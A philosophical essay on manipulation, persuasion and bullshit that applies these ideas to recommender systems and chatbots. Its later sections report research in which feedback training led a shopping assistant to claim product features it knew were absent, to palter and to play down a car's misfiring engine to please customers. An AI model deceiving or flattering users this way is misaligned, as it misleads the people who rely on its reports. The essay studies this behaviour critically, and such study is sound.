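Imagine a hundred such defendants, thirty of them guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits them all, because each is more likely to be innocent than guilty. If the investigation revealed the truth every time, she would convict thirty. The prosecutor can get more convictions from a less accurate investigation, which always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty but sometimes does so when the defendant is innocent. Suppose it wrongly points to guilt for a proportion *p* of the innocent. When the report points to guilt, the chance that the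 defendant really is guilty is then:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*p*)

The judge convicts as long as this is at least 0.5, so 0.7*p* can't be more than 0.3, and *p* can't be more than 3/7. The prosecutor chooses exactly 3/7. Since three-sevenths of the seventy innocent defendants is thirty, the results are as follows:

| Report and verdict | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt, judge convicts | 30 | 30 |
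| Points to innocence, judge acquits | 0 | 40 |

The judge therefore convicts sixty of the hundred defendants, although she knows that seventy are innocent. The prosecutor can't get more than sixty convictions, because only thirty defendants are guilty and the judge is willing to convict only if at least half of the people she convicts are guilty.

The prosecutor also can't make the judge more suspicious on average, because a rational person's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to what she believed before. The judge is certain of innocence in 40 per cent of cases and thinks guilt and innocence equally likely in the other 60 per cent, so her average probability of guilt is still 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. But the prosecutor loses nothing when a report convinces her that someone is innocent, because she would have acquitted that person anyway. He gains whenever a report raises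 her suspicion just far enough for her to convict.

Without the investigation, the judge is right about the seventy innocent defendants and wrong about the thirty guilty ones. With it, she correctly convicts the thirty guilty defendants and acquits forty innocent ones, but wrongly convicts the other thirty. She is right 70 per cent of the time either way. The investigation only replaces thirty wrongful acquittals with thirty wrongful convictions, which the prosecutor prefers.

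The effect is this large only because the standard of proof is low. If the judge convicted only when guilt was at least 90 per cent likely, the prosecutor could add only about three innocent people to the thirty guilty ones. The tie at 50 per cent matters much less. If the investigation implicated twenty-nine innocent people instead of thirty, the judge would slightly prefer to convict in all fifty-nine cases, and her verdicts overall would be right 71 per cent of the time.

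Has the prosecutor manipulated the judge? He hasn't harmed her by her own standard, since she gets as many verdicts right as she would have without him. He could, however, have designed an investigation that made her right every time, and compared with that he has cost her thirty correct verdicts. So whether he acts against her interests depends on which comparison we make. Barnhill's definition gives a clearer answer, because the judge's beliefs fit her evidence perfectly. She doesn't fall short of any ideal for belief, unless that ideal is to be certain of the truth, so the clause about self-interest never comes into play. (The thirty innocent people who go to prison have much more to complain about, but the prosecutor wasn't trying to influence *them*.)

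Whether the prosecutor acts against the judge's will depends on which description of her will we choose. Left alone, she would have acquitted everyone, and he gets her to convict sixty people. But she also wants to decide each case on the evidence, and she does. Under Goodin's complete test, the prosecutor does not manipulate her on either description, because he deceives nobody.

The prosecutor comes closest to counting as a manipulator under the idea that manipulators turn people's agency to their own purposes. He relies on the judge to draw the right conclusion from each report, and her good reasoning produces the convictions he wants. But Renzo also requires that the manipulator make her fall short in responding to her reasons. She doesn't fall short if her reasons are the evidence in front of her, but if they include facts she can't know, she falls short each time she convicts an innocent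 person. The prosecutor arranged for that to happen thirty times, though he also saved her from thirty mistakes about the guilty. Renzo's verdict therefore depends on which kind of reasons he means, and the same question makes Gorin's later proposal hard to assess.

Kamenica and Gentzkow call what the prosecutor does persuasion. When they introduce the general problem, they also write of a sender "manipulating her action for his own benefit", but as economists they don't need to distinguish the two. "Persuasion" is a defensible word because the judge has no false belief and no one has put pressure on her. She might complain about the prosecutor's power, saying he had too much control over what she could find out.

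A judge does not always learn more from a prosecutor whose aims are closer to hers. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing a sender's preferences closer to the listener's can reduce how much the sender communicates. A conflict of aims is therefore an unreliable sign even of how much the listener will learn.

### Rivals and employers

The prosecutor is unusual because he controls all the evidence. In ordinary bargaining, a buyer wants a low price and a seller wants a high one, and each can try to get the other to agree without manipulating him. Barnhill gives a simpler example in her chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), edited by Jongepier and Klenk. If I offer you a fair wage to look after my children and you accept, I have got you to do something for me without manipulating you, even though you want the money and I may only want an evening out.

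Courtroom advocates are similar. A defence lawyer wants an acquittal, while the jurors want the right verdict. If she exposes a real weakness in a witness's story, she uses the jurors' reasoning to get what she wants, but it would be strange to say that she manipulates them. Some other tactics that lawyers and negotiators use are more dubious. But a negotiator who makes a plain offer has the same conflict of aims with the other side as one who bluffs. If only the bluff is manipulative, the conflict can't be what makes it so. Cohen's two verdicts on David support the same conclusion, since David's aim is the same in both versions.

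Still, some cases seem to be manipulation mainly because one person uses another. The encyclopedia entry retells Joel Rudinow's story of a malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. He convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself, and the officer takes him to the hospital and asks the psychiatrist to admit him. She isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone at an officer's request. The malingerer seems to have manipulated her as well as the officer, although she believes nothing false and makes no mistake. Barnhill's definition excludes her case, because the malingerer changes her situation but not her attitudes. Someone who defines manipulation by its ends can say that he used her to carry out his plan.

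The political scientist William Riker called this sort of thing "heresthetic", meaning arranging the world so that you can win. His examples include gerrymandering, which is drawing the boundaries of electoral districts to favour one side. Voters in such a district vote as they like, and the result serves whoever drew the map. But it would be at least as natural to say that the mapmaker manipulated the election, rather than the voters. A patient with a genuine emergency may also use the hospital's rules to get a bed that the psychiatrist would rather keep free, without manipulating her. The malingerer differs because he got his claim to the bed by deceiving the police officer.

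If we also required the manipulator to hide the conflict of aims, the definition would not fit a boss whom Greenspan describes. Whenever he assigns an unpleasant task, he presents it as the alternative to an even worse one he might have assigned. In a variant one of her students reported, the employees also have to talk as if they had volunteered. They know he is giving them chores, so he isn't hiding much. But they must treat him as a benefactor, and they can't easily bargain with someone who is supposed to be doing them a favour.

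Greenspan thinks people who object to manipulation are objecting to this kind of unfairness, in which one side takes more than its fair share of power over the other's choice. She doesn't offer this as a definition, but it helps explain why the parent's open offer of a wage seems different from the boss's conduct, even though the parent and the boss both want someone else to do a job for them. The babysitter can ask for more money or say no, while the boss's employees can't even call the task an imposition. Greenspan would probably not call the prosecutor a manipulator, because she thinks restricting another person's choice on explicit terms isn't manipulation, though it may be unfair.

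### For the listener's own good

Manipulators and their targets can also want the same thing. Greenspan mentions a teacher who feigns uncritical enthusiasm for her academic field and ignores problems in it that might put beginners off. The teacher does this for her students' benefit, and they might agree with her aim if they could see the whole picture. Greenspan also describes someone who cheers up a melancholy friend by drawing his attention to the good things in his life. Announcing the plan might spoil it, because melancholy people sometimes want to dwell on their misfortunes. Greenspan considers such cases mostly benign but still calls them manipulation.

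She also describes a woman known for high academic standards whose colleagues want to refuse tenure to a female candidate. They put their colleague in charge of the committee so that nobody sees them criticising the candidate. She may know what they are doing and share their opinion of the candidate, and still resent being their puppet. A defender of the view about ends can reply that the colleagues also aim to avoid the blame, and that she doesn't share this aim.

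The paternalistic adviser has no further aim. He goes against his client's wish to spend the money now, but it is harder to say how he makes the client serve someone else's ends.

Renzo replies that the adviser still has an end of his own. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo imagines manipulating you so that you achieve a goal you already have. He has made your happiness his end, but he hasn't left you free to choose whether and how to pursue it. "I am still imposing my end on you", he writes, the end being to *ensure* that you reach your goal. In the same way, the client may want to be comfortable at eighty, but he never asked the adviser to ensure it.

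This describes the adviser well, who makes a decision that the client hadn't made for himself. The encyclopedia entry has a harder case, though it treats the case as a problem about autonomy. Tonya has decided, freely and for good reasons, to leave an abusive partner. When she is tempted to go back, her friend Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution. The entry doesn't specify the tactic, so suppose he tells her that all her friends would despise her for going back, although he knows they would be kind about it. She believes him and stays away.

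Irving wants Tonya to do what she resolved to do, which is in her interest. He acts against her will if we go by what she wants this evening, but not if we go by her resolution. Renzo can say that Tonya is making up her mind again this evening and that Irving has decided the matter for her. She wanted to leave and to be the one who decided, whereas he wants her to stay away whatever she now decides. This difference in their aims would explain why she might be angry if she found out, even if she was glad that she hadn't gone back.

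But suppose that on the day she left, Tonya asked Irving to stop her from ever going back, even by dishonest means. She has then given him the end of keeping her away, so it is hard to say that he is imposing it on her. If he now makes up her friends' contempt, he still seems to be manipulating her, though with her permission. Renzo could answer that she keeps her right to reconsider despite her earlier request, or that her permission means the trick isn't manipulation. The second answer doesn't fit cases such as a surprise party, where people happily agree that a friend has tricked them.

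Now suppose that Irving doesn't make anything up. He drives over and reminds Tonya, in painful detail, of the night she left. As in the first version, he is determined that she shouldn't go back, and he is trying to ensure that she achieves her goal. But those memories are her own reasons for leaving, and he is helping her give them their proper weight. Few people would call this manipulation. Irving has the same end in both versions, so the way he pursues it must make the first one manipulative.

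Renzo's definition can separate the two versions, because in the first Tonya does the right thing for the wrong reason. But it says that a manipulator interferes *in order to* make someone fall short, which is awkward because Irving would be just as pleased if Tonya stayed away for her own reasons. Klenk's cafeteria manager would likewise be pleased if the pupils chose salad for its vitamins. Renzo can reply that Irving does intend Tonya to act on a bad reason, because his plan works only if she does. That seems right about Irving, who invented the contempt for this purpose. But it makes Renzo's manipulator very similar to Noggle's, who is trying to cause a mistake, and it no longer matters whether Irving and Tonya want the same thing for her.

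## Whether manipulation and bullshit require an intention

Irving invented the contempt of Tonya's friends on purpose, and nearly every manipulator discussed so far has known what he was doing. Many definitions require manipulation to be intentional. In Whitfield's definition, the manipulator makes an "intentional attempt". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, whose manipulator applies pressure "in a deliberate and calculated way". But people also call someone manipulative when he has calculated nothing, and more recently they have begun to call software manipulative.

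### Joan's presents

Kate Manne, in *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive* (2014), describes a woman called Joan who gives lavish presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks she deserves. The presents make them feel guilty. Joan doesn't consciously intend this, and she would presumably be hurt if anyone suggested she did. Manne thinks Joan is still manipulating her relatives.

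The relatives' guilt can't show this by itself. Another aunt might give equally lavish presents because she enjoys choosing them, and her relatives might feel just as guilty about having sent her only a card, even though she isn't manipulating anybody. To tell the two aunts apart, we would have to look at when they give. If Joan's presents get bigger after a forgotten birthday and smaller after a visit, the attention they bring her seems to explain why she gives them, whatever she tells herself.

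In *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014), Marcia Baron borrows an idea from criminal law. A person can be guilty of some crimes without intending the harm if he was reckless, which means he went ahead despite a known risk. Baron thinks a manipulator likewise need not intend to manipulate, as long as he aims to get the other person to do something and is reckless about the means. This fits Joan if she knows she wants more visits and doesn't stop to ask how the presents will produce them. It fits her less well if she hides even that wish from herself, or if she has managed never to notice the guilt.

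Small children are a harder case. A newborn's crying gets its parents out of bed, but we wouldn't call that manipulation. A four-year-old who falls over, checks whether anyone is watching, and only then starts to wail is more like Joan. He has learned that wailing works. He probably has no plan he could describe, and it would be odd to call him reckless, since he can't yet consider what his parents have reason to do. If he is manipulating them, it is because he cries in order to get something.

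Manipulation that was once deliberate can become habitual. Suppose a father has been telling his children for thirty years, "Don't worry about me, I'll just sit here by myself." He may once have chosen the words for their effect, but now he says them without a conscious plan. He may still be acting intentionally, just as experienced drivers change gear intentionally without thinking about it.

A definition of manipulation could require a conscious plan, an aim that the person may not acknowledge, or only a lack of care about how one affects people. Requiring a conscious plan leaves out Joan and the father, and it would give people a reason not to examine their own motives. Requiring only a lack of care includes too many cases. A man who sighs loudly at his desk, wanting nothing from anyone, may make his colleagues feel so guilty that they do some of his work. He is inconsiderate, but he isn't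 manipulating them unless he sighs to get something from them. Manipulation therefore seems to require an aim, although the person need not admit to it.

Shlomo Cohen would disagree even with this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 2025 book treats an intention to operate someone like a mechanism as one of several features that make an influence more manipulative, none of which is necessary. He could count the sighing as slightly manipulative if it had enough of the other features.

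We can't directly observe an aim that someone doesn't acknowledge, so we infer Joan's from what makes her give larger or smaller presents. We can get the same kind of evidence about things that have no inner life.

### Programs that keep whatever works

Harry Brignull, who writes about deceptive web design, describes software that shows different versions of a page to different customers and then automatically adopts the one that performs best. Klenk uses this as an example of manipulation that nobody intends. A shop owner might switch the feature on and never look at the winning page, which has a countdown clock tied to no real deadline. Customers would still see the clock and hurry.

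The program kept the clock because the clock changed what people did, and would have kept it whether or not the clock meant anything. The mistaken adviser would have withdrawn his claim about the fund if he had found out that it was false. One could still say that the program's case involves no manipulation, because nobody meant to mislead the customers and the program can't intend anything. But this view overlooks the difference between the two cases, since it treats the customers and the adviser's client alike as having made a mistake, as people do when they misread a signpost.

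Another possibility is to blame the owner. He wanted sales and didn't care how the software got them, which is roughly Baron's combination of an aim and recklessness. Klenk agrees that the owner may be acting manipulatively, and points out that the influence is no accident, since he wanted to affect his customers. This seems right about an owner who could have looked and didn't. But suppose a more conscientious owner checks every page for tricks, and the program produces one too subtle for her to notice. She hasn't been careless, yet her customers have no better reason to hurry than his did. A large platform may also have hundreds of engineers, none of whom decided how the whole system should affect anyone. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, whom Klenk cites, argue that some manipulation by AI may be "emergent", so we can't reduce it to any human user's intentions.

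Klenk argues that what a system is for can take the place of a motive. As he explains in Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), YouTube's recommender system optimises for user engagement, and saying that it "wants" people to stay on the site is a metaphor for this. The influence is therefore unintended but not accidental. His general account of manipulation then needs only one change. We ask whether a method's function is to show people their reasons, rather than whether somebody chose it for that purpose. The function of a button offering the next video is to keep people watching, so by this standard it manipulates them.

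A definition of manipulation that leaves out intention is too broad if it requires only affecting someone's desires directly and bypassing their rational decision-making. Jessica Pepp and colleagues, who wrote *Manipulative Machines* (2022), give an example in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* A person sets off a sudden desire in a man called Daniel to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. This fits the definition, but Pepp and colleagues think it is plainly false that the person manipulated Daniel. We must therefore find a definition that covers the algorithms but not Daniel's case, or admit that we don't really know what we mean when we say that machines manipulate us. Pepp and colleagues are optimistic about finding one, and accept that "manipulate" can have a looser sense that doesn't require an intention.

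Function seems to be the missing condition. Nothing brought the person Daniel met to him because of the effect the meeting would have. If an advertising program had learned that pictures of people who resemble his former partner make him order whisky, and had shown him one for that reason, we would be much more willing to say that it manipulated him, even though he would have the same desire and might see much the same face.

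But functions are common, and Klenk allows that animals and even simple artefacts have goals in this sense. A cuckoo chick's begging call has the function of getting a warbler to feed it, not of revealing the warbler's reasons. Biologists call this manipulation, but few of them mean it as a criticism. A search engine on a hardware shop's website may show me exactly the hinge I asked for only because its makers tuned it to increase sales. By the functional standard, it has manipulated me. The case is the same as the strategic adviser's, except that a sales target replaces his motive. Klenk's worry about classing too much generative AI as manipulative applies here, since the word would then be useless for telling good uses from bad.

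He suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. A large difference would be a sign of manipulation. By this test, showing me the hinge was not manipulative, because a system designed purely to help me would have shown me the same one, but the countdown clock was. The test gives better verdicts than appealing to function alone, but it does so by judging the quality of what the customer received. It also no longer counts the strategic adviser as a manipulator, since an adviser who wanted to help the client would have mentioned the same record.

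However, the words alone wouldn't be enough to identify manipulation. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which may be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. He doubts that a program could learn to spot manipulation from text without information about how the text came about. That information may be easier to get about software than about people. Nobody can look up what Joan is trying to achieve, but a company can usually say which number its system was built to increase.

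Klenk's separate account of *being* manipulated, which depends on injustice, supports the customers' side but does not settle these questions. Technology can enable an injustice, as Klenk points out, so it can leave us manipulated even if it is doubtful that anyone or anything manipulated us.

### Soft and hard bullshit

Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a passage with probable next words. When a chatbot confidently describes a book that doesn't exist, its makers usually say that it has hallucinated. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater object to that word because it suggests that the program was trying to perceive the truth and failed, whereas they think it was never trying to.

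Hicks and his co-authors first divide talk that is indifferent to truth into two kinds. It is *hard* bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what he is up to, and *soft* bullshit if he doesn't. The Fourth of July orator produces hard bullshit, because he wants people to think he is telling them about the founders. Hicks and his co-authors conclude that language models produce at least soft bullshit. Whether the models also produce hard bullshit depends on whether we should say that they have intentions.

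On one view, indifference is simply the absence of an attitude towards the truth of what one says, so a program with no attitudes is automatically indifferent. Fisher (2024) grants this for the sake of argument but thinks the question then becomes whether the program says anything. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh", and pebbles on a beach may happen to spell "hi". Neither has any attitude towards truth, but we don't call them bullshitters, because they aren't saying anything. On the usual view, saying something requires intentions. If a language model has no intentions, then it doesn't say anything, so it can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says.

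Fisher therefore offers a replacement that mentions no mental states. "Mindless bullshitting" is issuing content in response to a prompt that seeks facts, without having assessed that content for truth or falsity. This definition relies partly on the asker's purpose instead of the speaker's intention. If I ask a chatbot for the capital of France, its answer functions as an assertion because I was looking for a fact, whereas a fairy tale I asked for would not. The definition excludes pebbles because they don't answer questions and nobody designed them to.

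A language model that mindlessly picks likely words is bullshitting by this definition, even when it correctly answers "Paris". But Fisher argues that a language model need not bullshit. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event. ChatGPT answered that it happened at a garden party or local event in the summer of 1992, and that Major emerged soaked, with a good-natured smile. When she asked again a month later, ChatGPT replied that there was no record of any such incident. The change probably didn't mean that the system had started checking its answers, because other users could still get the false story.

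Checking is possible in any case. A system can compare a draft with reference texts before showing it to the user, fetch passages from outside sources, or pass a calculation to a program that does the arithmetic. Fisher thinks that a model working in this way isn't bullshitting even when its answer is false, just as a person who repeats an honest error isn't. She adds that the sources needn't be good ones. (She even imagines a model that checks its answers and releases only the false ones. It would be doing something like lying, but it wouldn't be bullshitting.)

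Fisher's view departs furthest from Moberger's and Briciu's in her remark about sources. A chatbot that checked every medical answer against a homeopath's website would not count as bullshitting for Fisher, although a person who did the same would be one of Moberger's standard examples of a bullshitter. Fisher could consistently reply that she is describing a counterpart to Frankfurt's indifference, not to carelessness, but then ending mindless bullshitting may do little for the people who read the answers.

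### Judging the answer alone

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan objected to Hicks and his co-authors in 2025 on three grounds, which Wyatt sets out and develops in *Output first*. Models that developers have tuned for correctness do seem to track the truth to some extent, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. The comparison with a human bullshitter is strained, because he could have cared about truth and it is doubtful that a program could. And if models are indifferent to the truth of everything they produce, then everything they produce is bullshit, including the good answers. Gunkel and Coghlan conclude that people who want to know whether an answer is good may not care how the program arrived at it.

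Wyatt illustrates the last point with two cases. He asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a topic in the philosophy of truth, and none of the articles it lists exists. He asks Claude, another chatbot, to review a draft of his own paper as a tough referee would, and it finds serious flaws that he had missed. It is natural to call the list bullshit, but not the review. Hicks and his co-authors have to call both bullshit, and so does Fisher, unless something checked the review before Wyatt saw it.

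According to Wyatt, an assertion that someone offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. He defines bullshitting, without mentioning minds, as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. Suppose a model is trained to answer every question, but only on medical articles from this century. It is bullshitting if somebody asks it when Sally Hemings, whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved, was born, because medical articles seldom mention her. A model trained on American history that answers only when it has the relevant information isn't bullshitting if asked the same question.

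This simpler definition counts some honest mistakes as bullshit. If a librarian misremembers a shelf number and sends me to the wrong floor, her answer is bullshit by Wyatt's definition, because it furthers none of my aims. Cova's definition would exclude it, because a shelf number isn't presented as interesting. Another problem is that Wyatt's own restaurant example doesn't clearly fit Wyatt's definition. A waiter tells a visitor called Shane that a dish is "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and it turns out to be sardines in oil. Wyatt says that this helps with none of Shane's aims in choosing his dinner. But the name does tell him that the dish comes from the sea, which would matter if he hated fish.

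Wyatt doesn't claim that the case against looking at the process is decisive, and he accepts that a more careful account of the process might overcome at least two of the three objections. Such an account would have to distinguish a model that has no information about an answer from one that has it but doesn't use it. Researchers have run an experiment on this distinction.

### The Bullshit Index

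In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) treat language models as capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. They are replying to Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, who held that AI has no beliefs and so placed the fault in its designers' intentions. Liang and colleagues speak instead of a model's *effective* beliefs, meaning how it internally represents the facts, and its *effective* intent, meaning the outcomes it prioritises. This is close to Klenk's functional reading. Their Bullshit Index is meant to measure how far a model's claims depend on its effective beliefs.

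For each statement they need two things. One is the model's claim, which is 1 if it presents the statement as true and 0 if it presents it as false. The other is an estimate between 0 and 1 of how likely the model takes the statement to be, which they get by putting a multiple-choice question to the model and reading off the probability it gives to an answer. The index is then:

BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = ((*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *s*) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

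Here *m*₁ is the average estimate for statements the model claims are true, *m*₀ is the average for those it claims are false, *s* is the standard deviation of all the estimates, and *q* is the proportion of statements it claims are true. The quantity *r* is an ordinary correlation coefficient.

Suppose there are ten statements, and a model's estimate is 0.9 for five of them and 0.1 for the other five, so that *s* is 0.4. If the model affirms the likely five and denies the others, *r* is (0.8 / 0.4) × 0.5, or 1, and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, *r* is −1 and the index is again 0. Liang and colleagues want this result, because a systematic liar's claims depend on his beliefs as closely as an honest person's do. If the model instead affirms everything except one of the unlikely statements, *r* falls to a third and the index rises to 0.67. An index of 1 means that the claims have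 no linear relation to the estimates.

The main experiment took place in a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with some feature, such as a particular kind of screen, and can see only the prices. The assistant has information about the products. Liang and colleagues varied what it knew about the cheapest one, and compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of training that adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. In this case the training aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8b, a small model released in 2024:

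| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was there, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training worked, in that more than 80 per cent of answers now got the top rating, but the Bullshit Index also rose by 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues argue that the model had become uncommitted to reporting its information about the products, more than it had become confused about them. If so, its claims depended less on estimates that it still had, and Hicks and his co-authors described the wrong kind of indifference, at least for this model.

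Liang and colleagues also looked for bullshit in the answers themselves. They counted four forms:

- empty rhetoric, which is fluent but has no substance;
- weasel words, such as "many experts say";
- paltering, which means misleading people with true statements;
- unverified claims, which the model asserts without evidence.

In the simulated shop, empty rhetoric rose by 39.8% after the training, weasel words by 26.8%, paltering by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. The researchers then built a broader test of 2,400 scenarios, in which a hundred kinds of AI assistant sell or advise on something. The increases there were all between about 8% and 10%. In one scenario, the assistant has to sell a car whose engine misfires. The model GPT-4o-mini mentioned the misfires and added that they "may be an easy fix for someone handy with cars".

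Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, also became more harmful after the training, and it then harmed customers more than any other form. In a regression that related each form to how well customers' purchases suited them, the coefficient for paltering went from −0.49 to −0.89, while the coefficient for unverified claims hardly changed.

Another language model did the counting, since there were too many answers for people to read. When Liang and colleagues asked people to judge a sample, the people barely agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.03 and 0.18. The model matched the majority verdict 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and always matched it when at least four-fifths of the people agreed. Some cases are evidently clear, but someone who hopes to avoid arguing about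 motives by identifying bullshit from its content can't assume that readers will see the same defects.

### Whether a weak correlation is indifference

The index measures how closely a set of claims correlates with a set of estimates, which is only an indirect measure of indifference. A high value may be evidence of indifference, but it can have other causes. Noisy estimates, or a set of questions that all have the same answer, would weaken the correlation and so raise the index even for a perfectly honest speaker.

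The second problem seems to affect some of the published figures. On the broader test, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and the larger GPT-4o scored 0.987, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign of substantial indifference to truth. But this calculation used only scenarios in which the assistant knew of a drawback it ought to disclose. An honest assistant would have given a low estimate and a denial nearly every time. Because neither would vary much, there would be little to correlate, and the index could be close to 1 even for an honest model. (The correlations printed beside these scores are ten times too large to fit them, presumably because of a misplaced decimal point.) Liang and colleagues warn that scores so near the maximum may hide differences between conditions. The rise of 0.285 in the shop is better evidence because the facts varied there.

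The index can also be low when something is wrong. Carson's politician took care to say only what she believed, so her claims would match her estimates perfectly and she would score 0. The strategic adviser would also score 0 if he never had to say anything false. Paltering consists of true statements, so a model that learned to mislead customers entirely by paltering could do so without raising its index. This gap is serious because paltering was the form that grew most and did the most damage, and it is presumably one reason Liang and colleagues measured the four forms separately.

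A model that overstates its confidence can also get a low score on the index. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a system that is 70 per cent confident of its answers to fifty questions and gets thirty-five of them right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. But it states every answer flatly, and users who trust it will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. A model that likewise affirms whatever it finds 70 per cent likely and denies whatever it finds 30 per cent likely has an index of 0. Briciu would say that it is bullshitting, for the same reason that Lisa was when she called the fishing outstanding.

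At the opposite extreme, a salesman who says yes to every question, whatever he believes, is about as indifferent to truth as anyone could be. But he never claims that anything is false, so *m*₀ doesn't exist and his index is undefined.

The table is more revealing than the index because it comes close to Stokke and Fallis's 2025 test of whether a speaker would say the same thing for the same reasons whatever she believed. We usually have to guess what a person would have said if she had believed something else, but Liang and colleagues could change what the assistant knew and see what it said. After the training, it told customers that the feature was there about two-thirds of the time even when it knew that it wasn't, which is much like the case of Louise and her umbrella. The assistant wasn't completely indifferent to the truth, since it still made the claim more often when the feature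 was there. The test also depends on the speaker's reasons, which a program may not have. The best substitute is what the training rewarded, which in the shop was pleasing the customer.

DeVilling goes further and locates the indifference in the reward itself. He calls it "structural" and writes of "bullshit without bullshitter", arguing that human raters prefer fluent and confident answers, so truth makes no difference to what the model learns. That conclusion is too strong, because raters who notice a mistake will usually mark it down, and a developer can reward answers that a computer has checked. Truth therefore makes a difference where somebody can check the answer, and elsewhere the model learns to give answers that people like. A human bullshitter behaves in much the same way if he attends to the facts only as far as he needs to avoid being caught.

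These measurements don't test Frankfurt's other condition, that the bullshitter hides what he is up to. The customer in the simulated shop has a false idea of what the assistant is doing, because its answers look like reports of what it knows about the products. But an assistant can give that impression without trying to. To call its answers hard bullshit, we would have to show that it phrased them as reports *in order to* conceal its indifference, or at least that the training favoured the phrasing because it had that effect. Liang and colleagues showed that the training changed what the assistant claimed, but they didn't test whether customers would have rated it as highly if they had known that it would probably have said yes anyway.

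## Whether a speaker's purpose can make influence wrong

The assistant in the simulated shop was sometimes right when it said that a product had some feature. A customer who learned that it would probably have said so even if the product lacked the feature would have reason to stop trusting it, but it is less clear that she could complain about the true answer she got. The same question arises when the speaker is a person.

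Suppose two advisers each truthfully tell a client that a fund has beaten the market for ten years. The concerned adviser does so because she thinks her client would want to know, and the strategic adviser does so to earn a commission. Both clients have a good reason to buy, and both buy and do well. If the strategic adviser has done something wrong, his purpose must make it wrong, since the conversations are otherwise the same. But perhaps he did nothing wrong and only showed that he is a bad person to take advice from.

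### The doctor who dislikes her patient

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines a dying patient in great pain who wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him. His doctor dislikes him and gives him the drug, relishing the thought of his death. Thomson thinks the doctor has a serious moral fault but is still permitted to give the drug. The patient shouldn't have to wait for a doctor with better intentions. By the same reasoning, a client shouldn't have to wait for a nicer adviser to hear about the fund.

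McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, quotes a second argument from Thomson. A pilot in a just war asks whether he may bomb a military facility next to a children's hospital. Thomson imagines telling him that he may if he is aiming at the facility and merely foresees the children's deaths, but not if he is aiming at the children to terrorise the enemy. She writes, "What a queer performance this would be!" She thinks the pilot has to look at the facts about the bombing and can't settle the matter by "looking inward" at his intentions.

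The argument seems even stronger for the strategic adviser. If he asked whether he may mention the fund's record, it would be odd to answer that it depends on whether he wants to help the client or earn the commission. His silence would only deprive the client of a good reason to invest.

T. M. Scanlon reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. He begins with two cases in which intention seems to matter. In the first, a hospital has one patient who needs its entire supply of a drug and five others who could be saved by sharing it. The doctors may let the one die and save the five. In the second, the five need organs instead, and the one patient's organs would save them if he died. Everyone Scanlon has asked agrees that the doctors may not withhold the drug from him. This seems to be because they would be intending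 his death, whereas in the first case they would only foresee it.

Scanlon thinks there is a simpler explanation. One exception to the duty to give aid is that other people need the same drug, but the usefulness of the patient's organs is not an exception. Doctors who withhold the drug to get the organs are therefore mistaken about what justifies withholding it, and we naturally describe their mistake by mentioning what they intended. Scanlon says we confuse using moral principles to decide what to do with using them to assess how somebody decided. The doctors' intention matters to the assessment, but they would have no good reason to withhold the drug whatever they intended.

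On this view, an adviser who exaggerates to earn a commission acts wrongly, because a commission doesn't justify an exception to the rule against exaggerating. The strategic adviser didn't need an exception because he didn't exaggerate.

In the paper's abstract, Scanlon leaves open whether intention matters in other cases.

 

By the time he wrote *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon thought that a speaker's purpose rarely makes influence wrong. According to Grover's review of the book, also titled *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon holds that a person's reasons determine the *meaning* of what he does, which affects how much we should blame him, but seldom determine whether he may do it. In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, Gibbard illustrates this with a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only for the publicity. Nobody would tell the tyrant that he should have tortured the man, or that he deserves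 much credit for sparing him.

### Replies to Thomson and Scanlon

McMahan answers that people who think intentions matter needn't tell anyone to examine his own intentions. Someone who sincerely wants to know what he may do usually hasn't formed an intention yet. If he has already decided to kill the children in order to frighten the enemy, he can ask whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*, and there is nothing odd about telling him no.

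That seems right about the pilot, who would spare the children by staying at home. It helps less with the strategic adviser. He can't stop wanting the commission just because someone tells him to, and keeping quiet wouldn't spare his client any harm.

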